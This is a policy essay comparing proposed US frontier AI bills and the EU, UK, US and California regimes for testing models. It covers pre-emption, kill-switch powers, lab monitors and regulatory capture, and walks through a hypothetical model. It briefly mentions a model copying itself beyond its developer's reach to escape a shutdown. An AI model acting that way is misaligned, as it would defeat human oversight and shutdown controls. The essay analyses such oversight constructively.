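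The government has the stronger case on security, because its testers can draw on classified knowledge. Government and non-government testers could both work on a company's premises, but each extra organisation with deep access is another possible source of leaks.

Whether government or private testing would be faster depends on how many companies need testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a policy blueprint that relied on private assessors, points out that the private assessment industry would have to start from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories, it suggests, government testing could be both faster and more independent. It also warns that the effectiveness of requiring models to pass a test before release depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. If the centre had too few staff,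 a company might wait months for a decision or receive one after a superficial check.

Five companies would also be a poor market for private verifiers, because a verifier might depend on one or two of them for most of its income, even if it had many competitors. Private verification makes more sense for the larger number of less advanced developers, whom a small government team could not visit regularly. The SAFE AI Act's approach looks better for the few developers at the frontier, provided that Congress funds it and protects the evaluators from political interference.

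### How pre-emption fell out of the bills

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law can instead set a "floor", a minimum that states may exceed. Trahan's proposals moved from pre-emption to a floor within six months.

In June, she and Obernolte published a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The override focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so California's and New York's laws were directly at risk. In return, the draft offered federal rules for frontier developers, but its model testing programme was voluntary.

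In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption of state law. The July FRONTIER Act instead barred states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected. The November version lets states go further than the federal rules.

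California may soon use that freedom. On 18 November a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving the state the power to limit recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and placing independent monitors in AI laboratories. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect. Under the July bill, AI companies could have argued that a new law requiring monitors counted as a forbidden law on outside audits.

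Pre-emption still has supporters. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published her own framework for frontier AI in October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law must unify the rules and override state laws. He considers a patchwork of state laws costly, confusing and self-defeating.

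Complying with different states' reporting duties looks manageable because the existing state laws are so similar. It would be harder if states gained the power to stop models. A company could receive federal approval for a model and a Californian shutdown order the next day, and it might have to withdraw the model nationwide to comply. Congress could let states set stricter rules on testing and disclosure while giving one federal official the final decision on emergency shutdowns, but the states would then have to trust the federal government to act in an emergency.

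### A kill switch, a ban and other proposals

Several other bills address one part of the problem or go much further. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law, giving the centre a firmer legal basis but not the power to demand a model.

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A shutdown would work well for a model on the developer's own computers but would do little about published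 weights or a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

An older Senate bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would keep an advanced system off the market until it met federal safety criteria. The Department of Energy would run the tests, including red-teaming and outside evaluations (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has more experience handling dangerous secrets than the Commerce Department does.

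In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws but let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, which generally means they must take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Officials would still need tests to enforce such a ban, because they would have to decide when a model was approaching superintelligence.

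### Amodei's plan and the charge of "regulatory capture"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

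The 60-day waiting period would give evaluators time to examine a new model before it influenced its successor. But it would be useful only if the evaluators had enough access and staff to reach a conclusion, and if somebody could extend it when they found a problem.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit, for example through rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

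Anthropic's critics gained some support in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. In his view, the company's business interests had prevailed over its stated concerns about safety. The next month, critics from opposite sides of the AI debate accused Anthropic in a statement of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

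The charge fits the October draft better than the November plan. A rule that delays the use of much stronger models would mainly burden frontier companies, including Anthropic, and give those behind them time to catch up. Lawmakers can also exempt smaller developers, as the July FRONTIER Act did for outside verification. The bills from Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would all let the government block a dangerous model, so they do not simply adopt Anthropic's draft.

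Sacks still has a point about the details, because the largest companies could gain more from the rules than the public if developers could choose their own evaluators or use a passed test as a defence in court. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences. Legislators who worry about capture could start with that liability.

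### Prospects in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who sponsor all three of the main bills, will take control in January.

In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks between the election and the new Congress to push through their own bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) named the July FRONTIER Act as one candidate. Another was a reported bill from John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the two parties seemed far from agreeing on it.

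A party will need more than control of Congress to pass a law, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and the president can veto what Congress passes. The three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, who backs the SAFE AI Act. Trump's Super Intelligence Force did not take up legislation at its first official meeting.

An emergency shutdown power looks easier to pass than a requirement to license every model. It has sponsors in both parties, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Such a law would let officials act on a known danger, but to find the danger in time they would still need measures from the other bills, such as incident reports and tests of models that companies use internally.

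## Which does more: legal duties or a government testing institute?

The answer depends mainly on whether the developer cooperates. If it does, skilled testers with early access will usually learn more about a model than a regulator who reads the company's own report. If it refuses, an institute can do very little before release, while a law can at least impose a penalty.

### One model, four sets of rules

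On 1 October 2026, a hypothetical American company with annual revenue of $20 billion plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This is twelve times the EU's threshold but only 20% above California's, so if the company has modestly overestimated the compute, California's law might not apply at all. The company starts using the model for its own research on 4 January 2027, and plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 22 March. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has a testing agreement with CAISI. In February, a test with the safeguards switched off shows that the model can break into a well-defended network on its own.

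The European Commission should hear about the model first, because the company has to notify it by 15 October, more than eleven weeks before anyone uses the model. The notification includes the amount of computation but little about what the model can do. The AI Office gets the company's test results in the Model Report, which may not arrive until the day of release. Before then, the Office can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, test the model itself. If the company refuses, it could be fined up to $600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. In January the company might argue that the AI Act does not yet cover a model it uses only in-house, although the Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise.

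After the February result, the company must add protections or hold the model back if the risk exceeds the limits it set for itself. If it goes ahead anyway, the Commission can restrict or recall the model. The public may see summaries of the company's framework and report.

Britain's AISI learns about the model when the company decides to tell it. If the company allows six weeks, testing starts on 8 February, after five weeks of internal use. AISI's testers might well discover the hacking ability. They would then help the company strengthen its safeguards, and officials could warn ministers and likely victims. But nobody in the British government has a specific power to stop the launch. If the company refuses access, or the White House again asks it to wait, AISI has no remedy. The public sees only what AISI publishes, and AISI may not publish anything.

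In the United States, the company does not have to tell any federal official about the model in October or January. It can ask whether the model's hacking capabilities bring it under the June executive order, and offer the government access to the model for up to 30 days, starting on 30 January. CAISI can test the model for other dangers under the voluntary agreement. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but the company would remember that the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. No public rule sets out what happens after a bad test result, and outsiders would probably learn of such a result only from the company or a leak.

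California's officials have a right to summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If the company sent its last summary on 31 December, the next is due on 31 March, nine days after the launch. No Californian official has an express right to test the model. The company must follow its own safety framework and report its assessments when it releases the model, and each violation could cost it up to $1 million. Although the state does no testing itself, the public gets more from California's law than from any of the other arrangements.

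| | EU | UK | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When officials learn of the model | By 15 October | When the company chooses, here 8 February | When the company chooses, here 30 January | Possibly 31 March, after release |
| Who may test it | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | AISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer and anyone it invites |
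| If the developer refuses | Fine of up to $600 million | No penalty | No penalty under the order, but export controls are possible | No penalty for refusing tests; up to $1 million per violation of its reporting duties |
| After a bad result | Developer must apply its own risk limits; Commission can restrict or recall the model | Advice to the developer, warnings to others | No public rule | Developer must follow its own framework |
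| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | What AISI publishes | Almost nothing | Safety framework and transparency report |

On paper the EU does the most in this case. But the Commission had not announced a test of any model by early December 2026, so nobody knows how well it would use its powers.

### The case for legal duties

A law also binds unwilling developers. The AI Act applies to Meta even though the company refused to sign the Code, whereas AISI could test an unreleased Meta model only if Meta agreed.

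Legal duties also last longer than voluntary cooperation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the British regime as adequate on accountability, citing AISI's published reports and its Inspect software. It rates the regime as failing on "corrigibility" because access depends on the laboratories' cooperation, and notes that AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Legislators can also amend a statute, as the EU did in 2026, but that takes longer than a minister's instruction or a request from the White House.

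On 6 December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing because Britain could lose access to overseas models if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The EU's experience is partly reassuring, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its Code and stayed in its market. But the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so a company would lose much more by leaving. Reynolds also warned against laws that restrict the pace of AI development. A duty to give testers access need not slow development, especially if they can work while the company finishes its own tests.

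A more serious weakness is that the developer does most of the testing. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), current AI standards deal almost entirely with process, and no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI. An official can therefore confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning whether the model is safe enough.

Outside auditors help less when the developer chooses them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurers who assess the risk stand to lose their own money. This could work well for ordinary harm but is less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than its capital and so has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse.

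Laws also lag behind the technology. The Commission gained its first powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on models two years after the Act entered into force. In that time, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete would have grown eightfold even at the slower of AISI's two estimates, a doubling every eight months.

### The case for an institute

AISI was already testing models when the AI Act entered into force and can replace a test as soon as models outgrow it. Tech Policy Press's *From Safety to Innovation* describes such institutes as relatively free of bureaucracy. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests they may also have benefited from sensitive information held by other government agencies.

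According to the same study, being part of government probably helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused could expect tougher enforcement later. If so, voluntary access depends partly on the possibility of a law. A minister who publicly rules out compulsory testing, as Reynolds did, may weaken AISI's position the next time it asks for access to a model.

An institute that depends on companies may also soften its criticism of them. AISI publishes only some of its findings, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done this.

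Funding also limits what an institute can do. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called on AI companies, including Chinese ones, to let outsiders test their models before launch. She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, a share of about 0.004%. The comparison overstates the problem because an institute does not have to build the data centres that companies need. The number of people it can assign to each new model matters more.

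### Can the tester also be the enforcer?

In the EU, the Commission can both test a model and fine its developer. In some older industries, one public body also does both jobs. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine inspection regimes, most of them American, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. Public bodies did much of the checking for aircraft safety and for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, where mistakes can be catastrophic and information is sensitive. Private parties did most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to check and less potential for harm. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which assesses medical devices directly, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the assessment teams. A regulator can evidently build deep expertise, but the study did not measure which regimes work best.

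If the same agency tested models and enforced the law, a company's engineers could be less candid with the testers. Stein and colleagues suggest that teams testing advanced models might include senior people from the developer. Such a team could explore a model well, but it should not decide whether the developer had broken the law. An agency that has cleared a model may also be slow to admit after an accident that its test missed the danger.

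An agency's status as a regulator also does not guarantee that companies will keep it informed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules then, so the episode is weak evidence of how companies will treat it now.

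The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with researchers advising it. That suggests a sensible division of labour: the institute establishes what a model can do, and someone else decides what to do about it. The testers and the enforcer could sit in the same department if the testers had to pass on serious findings but could keep their informal conversations with engineers out of enforcement files. The enforcer would still need some technical staff of its own to tell strong findings from weak ones.

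### Comparisons with medicines, aircraft and reactors

Metreweli also compared AI testing with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Many of those checks began after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that the United States began requiring approval before medicines could be sold only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. Aviation was partly an exception, because industry leaders championed a 1926 law that made some certification compulsory. They thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without it. But regulators raised the standards significantly after accidents such as the 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon.

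Governments would have less chance to learn from accidents with AI. A regulator can ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine but, as Metreweli put it, "released models cannot be recalled". That is certainly true once a developer has published the weights.

Aviation's well-known safety standard, a failure rate of one in a billion (10^-9), is no easier to apply to AI. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that many new uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive a similar figure. Tests alone could not prove such a low rate either. AISI normally runs each task ten times, and testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a model's failure rate was below one in a billion.

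Approval procedures may be more useful. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers American aircraft rules as one example for AI regulation, since the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. Copies of an AI model are identical, so one approval could cover them all until the developer changed the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) draws on medicines regulation for a way to handle changes. In the EU and Britain, a company can make a minor change to a licensed drug after notifying the regulator, but needs approval for a major one. AI regulators would find it harder to distinguish minor changes from major ones, because a small software update can give a model a dangerous new ability.

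*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) identifies other differences between AI and aviation software. AI may acquire abilities that nobody foresaw, people may use it in unpredictable ways, and it can cause harm while still in development. The closest comparison for harm during development is the requirement to get permission for experiments. An American manufacturer needs a special certificate before it test-flies a new aircraft, and a company needs a permit before it builds a test reactor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) mentions both but relies more on the rules for pathogens, toxic chemicals and pesticides, because the harm from aircraft and reactor accidents is usually more local. That difference is hardly a reason to exempt AI developers, since the aircraft and reactor industries need permission even though the danger is local.

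A government could introduce such permission in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring companies to notify the government of large training runs, as the EU already does. Companies would later have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and might eventually need approval before starting a run.

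The history of nuclear power also helps explain why a law needs skilled testers to support it. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a speaker pointed out that early nuclear innovation took place in government laboratories, whereas private companies are developing AI. Governments therefore already had expertise in nuclear technology but have to acquire it in AI.

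### A law that guarantees access

In the imagined case, a British law could require the company to tell AISI about the training run in October and submit the model for testing before internal use began in January. AISI would have almost three months to prepare. It would report a dangerous result to a minister or regulator with the power to delay the model's use, and the company would have to publish a summary of the finding and how it responded. AISI would keep its present role as tester, but a developer could no longer end the arrangement at will, although an order from the US government could still interfere with it.

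Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's internal workings or involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's management and security and run simpler tests through the model's ordinary interface.

Even this narrower role would require hundreds of public staff in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. The study assumes that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, the four risks that the EU's Code requires developers to assess could take up to 48 people for one model, more than the roughly 40 in the AI Office's safety unit. These rough estimates date from 2024, when the study put the American generative AI industry at only $25 billion.

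Governments can share some of the work. If the AI Office had the legal power to obtain a model and AISI did not, the Office could test it with AISI's free Inspect software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that publicly available tools remain available when the institution that made them changes, but they offer only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on the results. Sharing those results would also matter because, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or classified American assessments.

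Over time, an AI institute could hand over its established tests to private auditors and concentrate on new dangers, which have no standard tests yet. Stein and colleagues found that regulators in aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity learned enough from continued access to companies' information to write more standard procedures, after which private auditors could take over some of the checks.
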